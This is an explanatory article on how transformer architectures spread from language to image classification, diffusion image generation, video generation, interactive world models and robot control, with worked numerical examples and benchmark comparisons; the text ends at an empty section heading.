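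Newer experiments give mixed results on whether transformers outperform other designs. *nnFoundation* (2026) pretrained transformers and convolutional networks on three-dimensional medical scans. Larger transformers did substantially better, while larger convolutional networks brought no consistent gain. The final models still included a small convolutional network alongside a large transformer. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compared designs for the part of a vision-language model that processes the image, using the same pretraining images and resolution for each. VMamba, a state-space model, performed better than the Vision Transformer and every other design tested. However, the comparison used only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and one would expect a plain transformer to do worst on a dataset that small.

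Convenience probably best explains why transformers spread. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept their changes small partly so that they could use existing software for language transformers almost unchanged. Smith and colleagues, although sceptical about accuracy, accept that using similar components for several kinds of data may be a practical advantage. A company that already trains language transformers can put image patches and words into the same network. This matters a great deal for a chatbot that has to read a photographed receipt, though ImageNet scores don't measure it.

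Researchers still build on the plain Vision Transformer. *ViT-5* (2026) updates its components one by one but keeps the basic layout, because that layout works across model sizes and many visual tasks.

### How diffusion turns noise into an image

Generating an image is harder than naming what is in one, because the network has to produce every detail. By 2022 most leading image generators used diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise. For each training image, the software picks one of 1,000 noise levels and mixes the image with random numbers:

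xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. The network receives the noisy image xₜ and the noise level t, and has to predict ε.

If a pixel has the value 0.8, ᾱₜ is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If the network predicts that the noise is −0.4, its squared error is 0.01, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The prediction also implies an estimate of the original pixel, (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 0.725, which is close to 0.8.

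To create an image, the software starts with pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, and repeats this perhaps 250 times. The early steps set the broad composition and the later ones fill in detail.

Two additions made diffusion practical. The first is compression by a separate network, the autoencoder, which shrinks a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Diffusion takes place on the smaller version, and the autoencoder then expands the result. The second is guidance, which makes the image fit the request more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the request and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. If the prediction is 0.3 with the request and 0.2 without it, and the guidance strength is 1.5, the software uses 0.2 + 1.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.35. Stronger guidance gives cleaner but less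 varied images.

### The diffusion transformer

The network that predicted the noise was usually a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. A U-Net is mostly convolutional, with a few self-attention layers where the image is smallest. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer closely based on the Vision Transformer. They cut the compressed image, a grid of 32 × 32 positions, into 2 × 2 patches, which makes 256 tokens.

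The transformer also needs the noise level and the category of image to draw as inputs. Adding these as two extra tokens worked, but the error nearly halved when a small network instead used them to set how strongly each layer rescales its vectors and how much it adds to the residual path. At the start of training, each layer adds nothing to that path.

Peebles and Xie measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. They trained 12 models, combining four network sizes with three patch sizes. FID fell steadily as the computation per pass rose from 0.3 to 118.6 billion operations. It made little difference whether the extra computation came from a larger network or from smaller patches. A small network with 2 × 2 patches did about as well as a wider one with 4 × 4 patches, because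 the smaller patches gave it four times as many tokens to process.

More denoising steps could not make up for a smaller network. With 1,000 steps, one model used 80.7 trillion operations per image and scored an FID of 25.9 (lower is better), while the next size up scored 23.7 with 128 steps and 15.2 trillion operations.

After longer training, the largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on 256 × 256 images. The best earlier diffusion model, which had a U-Net and used slightly less computation per pass, scored 3.60. Without guidance, the transformer scored 9.62 and the U-Net model 10.56. Guidance, which doesn't change the architecture, therefore lowered both scores far more than switching to a transformer did. At 512 × 512, the transformer scored 3.04, better than earlier diffusion models, but StyleGAN-XL, an older type of generator, had already reached 2.41.

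Peebles and Xie did not train a U-Net with the same budget and settings, so their results show that a transformer can generate images well, but not that it is the best design. Later experiments suggest that other designs can perform as well. *U-DiTs* (2024) added the U-Net's shrinking and enlarging stages to a diffusion transformer and got better images with less computation. *DiCo* (2025) used convolution throughout, and its billion-weight model reached an FID of 1.90 on ImageNet. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaced self-attention with a convolutional operation and improved both quality and speed. All of these tests used standard research datasets, and it is unclear whether the results would hold for a commercial generator that must follow long written requests.

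Diffusion models also have scaling laws. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) fits their loss with the same kind of curve as for language, including a floor that the loss cannot go below, because many different originals could have produced the same noisy image. Returns to compute diminish steeply here as well. The exponent in one fit is only 0.014, so ten times the compute removes about 3% of the reducible loss, compared with 19% for the modern transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on text. This does not mean that images improve more slowly than text, because the two losses measure different kinds of error.

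### What was new and what carried over

| Part | Language model | Vision Transformer | Diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | piece of a word | 16 × 16 patch of pixels | 2 × 2 patch of a compressed image |
| Training objective | predict the next token | name the category | predict the noise |
| Attention | earlier tokens only | all tokens | all tokens |
| Layers | self-attention and feed-forward | the same | the same, adjusted for noise level and category |
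| Separate networks | none | none | convolutional autoencoder |

Most of the new work was on the network's inputs and outputs, meaning how an image becomes tokens and what the network must predict. Little of this was invented for the purpose. Other researchers had tried 2 × 2 patches before the Vision Transformer, and the dimensions of its two smaller versions came from BERT, a Google language model. Peebles and Xie took the objective of predicting noise and nearly all their training settings from earlier U-Net models. Their autoencoder came from Stable Diffusion and used convolutions, so their image generator was still partly convolutional.

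### Image generation in 2026

Some generators have since moved even closer to language models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single network that takes in and produces text, sound and images. OpenAI (2025) contrasted the image feature, released in March 2025, with DALL·E, its earlier diffusion model. GPT-4o is autoregressive, so it produces an image piece by piece, each based on what came before, as it does with text. Diffusion may still play a part. The newsletter Interconnects reported the best guess at the time, which was that GPT-4o makes a first version this way and a diffusion model then finishes it.

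A single network for text and images can apply what it learned from text to images, and can also plan. Images 2.0, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first image model that could reason before drawing, and it could produce up to eight images with the same characters and objects, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that its successor, Images 2.5, was better at preserving a person's appearance over several rounds of edits. Images 2.6, released in November, lets developers set how much the model plans a scene and can draw frames that loop as a short animation, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

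OpenAI's models have led the rankings for much of the year. In September its GPT Image 2 had 1,339 points in Artificial Analysis's blind votes, against 1,254 for Google's Nano Banana 2 in fifth place, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude*. By the usual formula for such ratings, that 85-point lead means GPT Image 2 would win about 62% of direct comparisons between the two. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was the highest-ranked Chinese model in a separate ranking by Arena in late November, in 11th place.

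Smaller models have improved too. In February, Alibaba cut its image model from 20 billion weights to 7 billion and added image editing, The Decoder reported in *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy*. The September version can produce an image in under 30 seconds on a home computer's graphics card, according to Martindale (2026) in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*.

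People used to be able to recognise weak image generators by their broken anatomy, garbled lettering and wrong numbers of objects. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that these mistakes have become less common in the best models. In its tests, judged by 13 production professionals, GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, but in direct comparisons the difference was too small to be statistically clear.

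The best models still fail to follow some simple requests. On 4 December 2026 the design company Linearity gave four prompts to five current models, with one attempt each. Linearity's *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana* reports that three models, including one of the two versions of Images 2.6, returned a festival poster without any of the requested words. The other two spelled every character correctly. One model added a leather strap when asked for a plain water bottle. Linearity has an interest in the poster result because it sells software in which users type the lettering themselves, but it notes that the version of Images 2.6 that left out the words had written poster text correctly on other prompts. The models can therefore draw the words, but they do not do so reliably.

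## How were transformers extended to video?

Developers extended the diffusion transformer from images to video by dividing the input into tokens along time as well as height and width. The layers hardly changed. The difficulty was the amount of computation, since five seconds of video can contain as many tokens as a short novel.

### From pixels to tokens

Wan, an open video model from Alibaba, follows the usual procedure. *Wan* (2025) describes how it handles a five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels:

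1. With three colours per pixel, the clip consists of about 224 million numbers.
2. An autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, except that the first frame keeps a time slot to itself. The result is a grid of 21 × 90 × 160 positions with 16 numbers at each, or 4.8 million numbers.
3. The transformer's first layer joins each square of 2 × 2 positions into one token, which leaves 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. A typical token covers 16 × 16 pixels over four frames.
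4. Denoising and expansion then work as they do for images, except that the transformer processes the tokens of all the frames together.

Tencent's model uses the same compression factors, according to *HunyuanVideo* (2024). Wan brings in the text prompt through separate attention operations. MiniMax H3, a Chinese model from August 2026, instead processes text, picture and sound tokens with the same transformer weights, as *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) notes.

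### How the cost grows

Because the comparisons in self-attention grow with the square of the number of tokens, longer clips quickly become expensive:

| Clip at 1280 × 720 | Grid (time × height × width) | Tokens | Comparisons per attention operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 1 × 45 × 80 | 3,600 | 13 million |
| 81 frames | 21 × 45 × 80 | 75,600 | 5.7 billion |
| 161 frames | 41 × 45 × 80 | 147,600 | 21.8 billion |

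The rest of the layer grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. *Wan* gives the cost of a layer as

αsh² + βs²h

for s tokens with vectors of h numbers, where α and β are constants. The first term covers the feed-forward network and the other multiplications by learned matrices, and the second covers the comparisons. With a million tokens, attention can take up to 95% of the training time.

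Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Video Generation with Sliding Tile Attention*, timed HunyuanVideo on a high-end graphics chip. A five-second clip had about 115,000 tokens and took 945 seconds to generate, 800 of them for attention. For the smaller HunyuanVideo 1.5, the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2.0 seconds per denoising step for 121 frames and 5.5 seconds for 241. Doubling the length therefore made each step take 2.7 times as long, between the factor of 2 for the feed-forward part and the factor of 4 for attention.

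Earlier video models avoided most of this computation by alternating two kinds of attention. In one layer a token attended only to its own frame, and in the next only to the same place in other frames. In the 81-frame example, each token would need about 3,600 + 21 comparisons instead of 75,600. But a moving ball is in a different place in the next frame, and neither layer connects the two positions directly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why leading models have largely gone back to full attention. Full attention is closer to the 2017 transformer than the video-specific design it replaced, but it needs about twenty times as many comparisons.

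### Making it affordable

Many of the comparisons between tokens matter little. In HunyuanVideo, Zhang and colleagues found that a window of nearby tokens, about 16% of the total, received 70% of the attention. They restricted attention to such windows, sized for each attention head, which cut the time to generate a clip from 945 to 685 seconds without retraining. With narrower windows and eight hours of further training on eight chips, the model took 268 seconds, and its score on VBench, an automatic test of video quality, fell by only 0.09%.

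The relevant tokens are not always nearby, so *Token2Tile* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) groups tokens by similarity instead. It computes exact attention for the most relevant groups and uses an average for each of the others. The averages are necessary because the other groups together can account for much of the attention. When each token attended exactly to only 1% of the others, it missed 32–68% of its attention, and leaving that part out made the error up to 27 times as large. On eight chips, the method cut MiniMax H3's time for a clip from 109 to 73 seconds.

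H3 also uses coarser tokens, each covering 32 × 32 pixels over up to four frames. A video of 243 frames at 1344 × 768 becomes roughly 61,000 picture tokens, compared with about 246,000 under Wan's scheme, so attention needs about a sixteenth of the comparisons. The drawback is that each token stands for up to 12,288 colour values, more than twice the 5,376 numbers in its vector. Even with this compression, Wu and colleagues found that attention took 64% of each denoising step.

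Other methods reduce the work of repeated denoising. Wan reuses some attention results from one step to the next, which makes generation 1.62 times as fast, and using 8-bit arithmetic in attention speeds it up by another factor of 1.27. Wan takes about 50 steps per clip, while distilled versions of H3 take as few as two. These savings overlap. On versions of H3 that take eight steps, Wu and colleagues' method made the whole process only 3–11% faster. In *Sol-H3* (2026), H3 saves work by drafting a clip at low resolution, which a second model then refines. Wan's training also began at low resolution, first with images and then with clips, and moved to full-resolution clips only at the end.

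Together these methods have brought video generation to home computers. HunyuanVideo 1.5 can make a 121-frame clip on a single consumer graphics card, using 13.6 gigabytes of its memory. Shi and Shi (2026), in *Running a 20B Video Diffusion Transformer on Consumer Hardware*, ran H3 on a Mac mini. In a blind review, the clips were mediocre, averaging about 3 out of 5 for structure, consistency over time and visible flaws.

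### From Sora to the models of late 2026

In February 2024, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* introduced Sora, a diffusion transformer that could generate up to a minute of high-definition video. OpenAI trained it on both videos and images, treating each image as a one-frame video. It compared clips made from the same inputs and starting noise as training compute increased, and their quality improved markedly. This supports the view that a fixed design can keep improving, but it is weak evidence on its own because OpenAI chose the clips and published no scores.

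Companies later published more comparable results, mostly from blind votes between pairs of clips. At the end of November 2025, Runway's Gen-4.5 led Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking with 1,247 points, ahead of Google's Veo 3 with 1,226 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro with 1,206, according to The Decoder's *Runway’s Gen-4.5 edges past Google and OpenAI in text-to-video benchmark* (2025). A 21-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. These ratings compare models only with their rivals at the time, so they don't show how much video generation has improved over the years.

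Clip length is easier to compare, and it has not grown steadily:

| Model | Date | Longest single clip |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | February 2024 | 60 seconds |
| MiniMax H3 | August 2026 | 15 seconds |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | August 2026 | 30 seconds |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | November 2026 | 15 seconds |

Sora's one-minute video was a research result, whereas the later figures are for clips customers can order, and the three newer models also generate sound. Still, the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length, which gives companies a reason to keep clips short. Prices have become low enough for routine use. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) reports that Google charges $0.07 a second, 30% less than for the previous version. At that rate, a 15-second clip costs about a dollar.

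The designs of the best closed models are only partly known. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) calls the first version transformer-based and cites the 2017 paper, but The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* reports that at launch Google had not explained how the architecture differed from Veo 3's. H3 is better evidence that diffusion transformers remain competitive, because its weights are public. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI* reports that H3 entered Artificial Analysis's rankings second for text-to-video and first for video editing. An open-weight model was still among the top three in mid-November, according to Sutter's *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

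### Worlds that respond to the user

An interactive world model generates video that changes as the user presses keys or types instructions. Wan can work on all the frames of a clip together, but an interactive model must produce frames in order, because later frames depend on input the user hasn't given yet. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) describes Genie 3, Google DeepMind's August 2025 model, as autoregressive, like a language model. At 24 frames a second, Genie 3 has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame.

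Its successor, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026. It adds sound and spoken dialogue and lets users change the weather or introduce a character while the scene runs. DeepMind also reports more convincing collisions and aerodynamics, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. The article says scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. That comparison is doubtful, since Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) had already promised "a few minutes" in *Genie 3*. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that details still drift over longer sessions and that text within the scene is unreliable.

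Part of Genie 4's improvement comes from a Gemini language model outside the video network, which plans the steps of a scene and checks the frames. The longer sequences of events therefore don't show what the video model can do alone.

### Tasks without specific training

Language models learned to translate and summarise without separate training for each task. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether video models are similarly general across visual tasks. They gave Veo an image as the first frame and a written instruction, then examined the eight-second video it produced. To test maze solving, for example, they asked for a video of a red circle sliding along the white path to a green circle, and a program checked every frame for illegal moves.

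They analysed 18,384 videos. Of these, 744 came from a broad survey in which Veo 3 attempted 62 tasks 12 times each. The other 17,640 came from seven tasks that the researchers scored more systematically, mostly with up to ten attempts per image. Some of the results were:

| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a 5 × 5 maze at least once in ten attempts | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Line up all the animals in a picture, correct number at least once in ten attempts | 93% | about 69% by guessing |
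| Outline the edges in a photograph (score from 0 to 1, best of ten attempts) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Colour each object separately (overlap from 0 to 1, best of ten attempts) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image model Nano Banana |
| Complete a visual analogy that involves rotation or reflection, one attempt | below 33% | 33% by guessing |

Google announced Veo 2 only about half a year before Veo 3. Veo 2 did no better than chance at counting animals and failed at every kind of analogy, while Veo 3 could complete those involving a change of colour or size. Veo 3 was also much better at completing symmetrical patterns. In the seventh task, image editing, Veo 3 preserved details well but often added unwanted movement.

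These results show breadth, but much less reliability. A model with a 14% chance of solving each maze on any one attempt would solve 78% of them within ten attempts. In the survey, Veo 3 sorted numbered bubbles correctly in only one of 12 attempts. When the researchers asked for a person to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium, the person succeeded with a tool in 11 videos, but the tool passed through the glass in ten of them.

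The wording of the prompt also mattered greatly. On symmetrical patterns, scores from the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, but such large differences could equally mean that the model has not learned the general rule.

A language model also rewrites each request before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably supplied the answers to some tasks, such as simple Sudokus. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation from the image, so that explanation is less likely for those tasks. Google has not published Veo's training data, so outsiders cannot check how many animated mazes it included. Because the researchers treated the whole system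 as a black box, the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 cannot show how much a model gains while its architecture stays fixed.

### Physical laws or similar cases?

A video model can generate a convincing fall without having learned how gravity works. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model has learned the dynamics, or only because the text mentioned falling. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits Veo 3 with respecting gravity and momentum when asked for a basketball bouncing downstairs, but that request already states what the ball should do.

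Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided the problem by using no text. They trained small diffusion transformers on simulated videos of coloured balls that rolled, collided or fell. Each model received the first three frames, enough to determine the balls' speeds, and had to generate the rest. A program then compared the speeds in the generated frames with the correct ones.

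The models became nearly perfect on speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the average error fell from 0.022 with a small network and 30,000 videos to 0.012 with 310 million weights and 3 million videos. Measurement alone caused an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the large network's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high, and neither more data nor more weights reduced it consistently.

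Further experiments suggested that the models were copying similar cases from their training data. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls, a medium-speed ball in its videos tended to speed up or slow down towards one of those extremes. They also trained a model on fast balls rolling in both directions and then showed it a slow one. Sometimes the slow ball reversed, probably because the closest match among the training videos was a ball moving the other way.

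The models also relied on some kinds of similarity more than others. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned a blue ball into a blue square and a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. In similar comparisons, colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape.

Scale helped much more when the test combined familiar parts in a new way. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight types of object, four at a time, which allows 70 combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and asked people whether the generated videos looked physically wrong:

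| Weights | Combinations in training | Physically wrong videos of new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 24% |

Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so variety and quantity increased together. Kang and colleagues think variety matters more. If they are right, a commercial model trained on vast amounts of real footage could handle most everyday scenes by combining what it has seen, but would still fail in unusual ones.

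The experiment gives reason to doubt that models learn physical laws from video, but it does not show that the transformer is the cause, because Kang and colleagues did not train another architecture on the same videos. They found that more scale did not help outside the training range, but they tested only very simple scenes and small networks, the largest of which had less than a fortieth of the weights of H3's diffusion transformer.

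### What has improved since

Newer benchmarks test a wider range of scenes. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it obeys: objects do not start moving without a force, solid objects keep their shape, liquids flow naturally, objects do not pass through one another, and unsupported objects fall. The walnut video in which the tool passes through the glass would lose the fourth point. The test can find violations, but a perfect score would not show whether a model had learned the laws or had simply seen enough similar scenes.

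Developers of video models now acknowledge different failures than they did in 2024. That year, OpenAI said that Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering, and that food did not always change when someone ate it. In late 2025, Runway reported that in Gen-4.5's videos doors could open before anyone pushed the handle, objects could vanish after being briefly hidden, and badly aimed shots went in too often. A year later, Google listed fast sports and complex physics among the remaining weaknesses of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. The problems seem to have moved towards harder scenes, though each company chose its own examples and none gave a failure rate.

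*World Models*, a survey from June 2026, reaches a similar conclusion to Kang and colleagues'. Current models reproduce regularities that usually agree with physics, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but nothing forces their output to obey physical laws. The survey suggests adding explicit physical rules, three-dimensional scenes or a conventional simulator, which would change the architecture. It leaves open whether models can learn enough by watching video or must act in the world and observe the consequences.

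## How were transformers brought to robot control, and how well do they do?

A robot model takes in camera images and an instruction, and must output movements quickly enough to react when the scene changes. Engineers adapted the transformer to this task by turning movements into tokens, as others had done with image patches and blocks of video. Training data have been harder to find, because the internet holds vast amounts of text and video but very few recordings that pair a robot's camera images with the commands sent to its motors.

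### Turning movements into tokens

In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google (2022) trained a transformer to control a one-armed wheeled robot. Each action consists of 11 numbers: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the base, and one that selects whether to move the arm, move the base or stop. The software divides each number's range into 256 equal bins and uses the bin's number as the token. Suppose the hand can move up to 10 cm in either direction along an axis. Each bin is then 0.78 mm wide, and a forward movement of 3 cm falls into bin 166, counting from zero. The middle of that bin is 3.008 cm, so rounding changes the movement by less than a tenth of a millimetre.

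People recorded about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. The network learned to predict the demonstrator's next action, using the same measure of error as a language model that predicts the next word. Only part of the network was a transformer. A convolutional network converted each of the last six camera images into 81 tokens, another component condensed each set of 81 to eight, and the transformer processed the resulting 48. The whole network had only 35 million weights, so it could choose three actions a second. It succeeded 97% of the time on the more than 700 instructions in its training data.

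Seven months later the team tried to give robots knowledge from the web. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started from two existing vision-language models, which take in images and text and write text, and added no new weights. They expressed each action as eight integers: one for whether to stop, three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. With the range from the earlier example, "0 166 128 128 128 128 128 255" would mean carry on, move the hand 3 cm along one axis, keep everything else nearly still and set the gripper to one end of its range. One model already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, so it could write actions with its existing vocabulary. In the other, the researchers reassigned the 256 rarest tokens to stand for the integers. They then trained both models on a mixture of robot demonstrations and the original web data, such as questions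 about photographs. They call the result a vision-language-action model.

About 6,000 trials tested how well the RT-2 models coped with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and instructions. RT-2 could place an object on a particular number or icon, and pick up the smallest object or the one closest to another, although no robot demonstration had involved such instructions. When it wrote out a reasoning step before acting, it could choose a rock as an improvised hammer or an energy drink for someone who was tired. But its web training data did not teach it new movements, so it could only apply the skills in the demonstrations, such as picking up and placing, to new targets.

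RT-2 generalised much better than earlier models trained on the same robot data, including RT-1. But its largest version had 55 billion weights, almost 1,600 times as many as RT-1, so the improvement could have come from web knowledge, size or both. Better evidence for the effect of web data comes from training the same model on different data. Models that continued to train on web data alongside the robot data generalised better than models that trained on robot data alone.

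RT-2 is a clear case of an architecture moving into a new field unchanged, since the same network with the same kind of output could describe a photograph or move a robot's arm. But the largest version, which had to run on a group of chips in the cloud, produced only one to three actions a second, and a version with 5 billion weights produced about five.

### A separate network for motion

The American start-up Physical Intelligence changed the output in its 2024 model, π0. The model keeps a pretrained vision-language model for its general knowledge and adds flow matching to produce continuous motion (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026, *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*).

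Flow matching is closely related to the diffusion that image generators use, but the network predicts the difference ε − x between the noise ε and the correct movement x, not the noise alone. Its training input is a mixture of the two, (1 − τ)x + τε, where τ is the share of noise. If the correct value for a joint is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, an equal mixture is 0.2 and the right prediction is −1.2. In use, the network might start from −0.4 and subtract a fifth of the predicted difference in each of five steps. With perfect predictions, this gives −0.16, 0.08, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.80. The result can be any number, so no bins are needed.

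*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of this design. This version's action expert, a separate transformer with 860 million weights, plans 50 consecutive robot commands at once in only five denoising steps. Most of the company's robots receive 50 commands a second, so a plan covers one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new plan based on more recent images.

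This avoids a lot of computation. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per command, or 700 for the whole plan. A model that wrote them one token at a time, as RT-2 does, would have to run all its layers 700 times, though engineers have since found ways to compress actions into fewer tokens. Starting from noise also helps when there are several good ways to move. If demonstrators sometimes go around a cup on the left and sometimes on the right, a network that outputs the average movement would drive the hand into the cup, whereas starting from different noise can take the hand to either side.

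π0.7 therefore departs from RT-2's simple recipe, but not from the transformer. The 50 commands are tokens in the action expert, which uses attention to read the vectors inside the vision-language model. Ai and colleagues still train the vision-language part to predict discrete action tokens because that training is more stable, and they prevent the action expert's errors from altering its weights.

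### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

π0.7 has about 5 billion weights in total and builds on Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google. A second model can supply pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, such as a shirt with one sleeve folded in. Ai and colleagues call this second model lightweight, although the image model it is based on has 14 billion weights.

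The hardest test of π0.7's transfer between robots was folding a T-shirt with two UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial robots. The researchers had collected folding demonstrations mostly on a smaller, lighter robot and none on the UR5e. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts. People controlling the smaller robot usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above with the UR5e arms, which suits their shape better.

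For comparison, ten operators with an average of 375 hours of practice at controlling robots remotely tried the same task on the UR5e and succeeded 80.6% of the time. On average, they completed slightly more of the task than π0.7 did, 90.9% against 85.6%. This is a demanding comparison, but it does not mean that π0.7 folds as well as a person does by hand, because the operators found the arms awkward to control and were scored only on their first attempts at the task with this robot.

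π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had trained on. A single version matched specialist models that the company had trained separately to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it usually succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time.

### How new was the air-fryer task?

Physical Intelligence also instructed π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given only that instruction, the robot made some false starts and completed part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person coached it with steps such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the recorded coaching to train a component that issues the steps, and the robot did about as well without a person.

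The company searched its training data for anything similar. It found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and material in DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations, and described them as quite different from what its robot did. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the company's video of the DROID example, a robot arm opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. That is nearly the same task with a different object and arm.

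Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much varied data. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that users will not care where the pieces came from. That is a fair answer for users, but the source of the pieces matters more to forecasters, because a model that needs a closely similar example of every task will improve only as fast as people record such examples. The air-fryer test cannot show whether π0.7 is that kind of model.

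A controlled experiment by Ai and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained one version of their model without the most varied 20% of their robot data and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on new short tasks, although both had the same amount of data. Variety therefore helps with tasks for which nobody has collected demonstrations, even if some of the benefit comes from near matches in the data.

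### Recipe or architecture?

The main novelty in π0.7 is that the model receives more information during training. Earlier versions received a short description of the task. π0.7 also receives the current step, sometimes a picture of the goal, and labels for the recording's speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. In use, the software always sets the labels to quality 5 and no mistakes. The labels let the company train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to copy them.

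To test this, Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as worse demonstrations were added with the labels, but could decline without them.

According to The Decoder, the company says the training recipe was decisive, not the architecture. In the paper, Ai and colleagues are more cautious, writing that they were less concerned with proposing a new architecture than with a method for using more varied data. They did change the design somewhat, for example by adding a component that compresses the last few seconds of video so the robot can remember what it has just done. Their experiments show that the recipe matters a great deal, but not how much the architecture matters, because they did not train a different architecture with the same recipe. The results are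 still some evidence against the stagnation argument, since the new abilities came mostly without changes to the architecture.

### World-action models

A vision-language model has learned what a cup is and what people use it for, but mostly from still pictures and text, which show little of how a cup moves when someone pushes it. World-action models instead start from a video generator, which is then trained to predict the robot's actions together with the next video frames. Researchers hope that a network that can predict how a scene will change can also predict which movement would produce a desired change.

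Making this work on a humanoid robot is complicated because such a robot does not do exactly what the model tells it. A separate controller adjusts each command to keep the robot balanced, so a request to lean and reach may leave the hand in a different place. A model that sees only the command and the resulting video has to work out both how the body responded and how the body's movement changed the scene. Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *HWAM*, therefore have their model predict the body's actual position after each command. They train the same network on three kinds of problem:

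1. From the current images, predict the commands and the body positions that follow. This is the only one the robot needs in use.
2. From the commands and body positions, predict the video.
3. From the video, work out the commands and body positions.

The model compresses its video with Wan's autoencoder, so video generation and robot control share a component as well as an architecture. On a candy-picking task with a real humanoid, the model succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 43.3% for Fast-WAM, an earlier world-action model. Both models use video generation only as an extra training task and don't generate video while the robot is working, because the robot needs only the actions.

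*UniWAM* (2026) describes vision-language-action models as good at reasoning but weak at modeling how the world moves, and world-action models as the reverse. Its model connects a vision-language model, a video generator and an action network through shared attention. It learns from about 10,000 hours of recordings, half from robots and half from cameras worn by people working with their hands, and from 8.3 million questions and answers about images and video. The human recordings train only the language and video parts, because their estimates of hand movement are too imprecise for the action network to copy.

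### How much does more data help?

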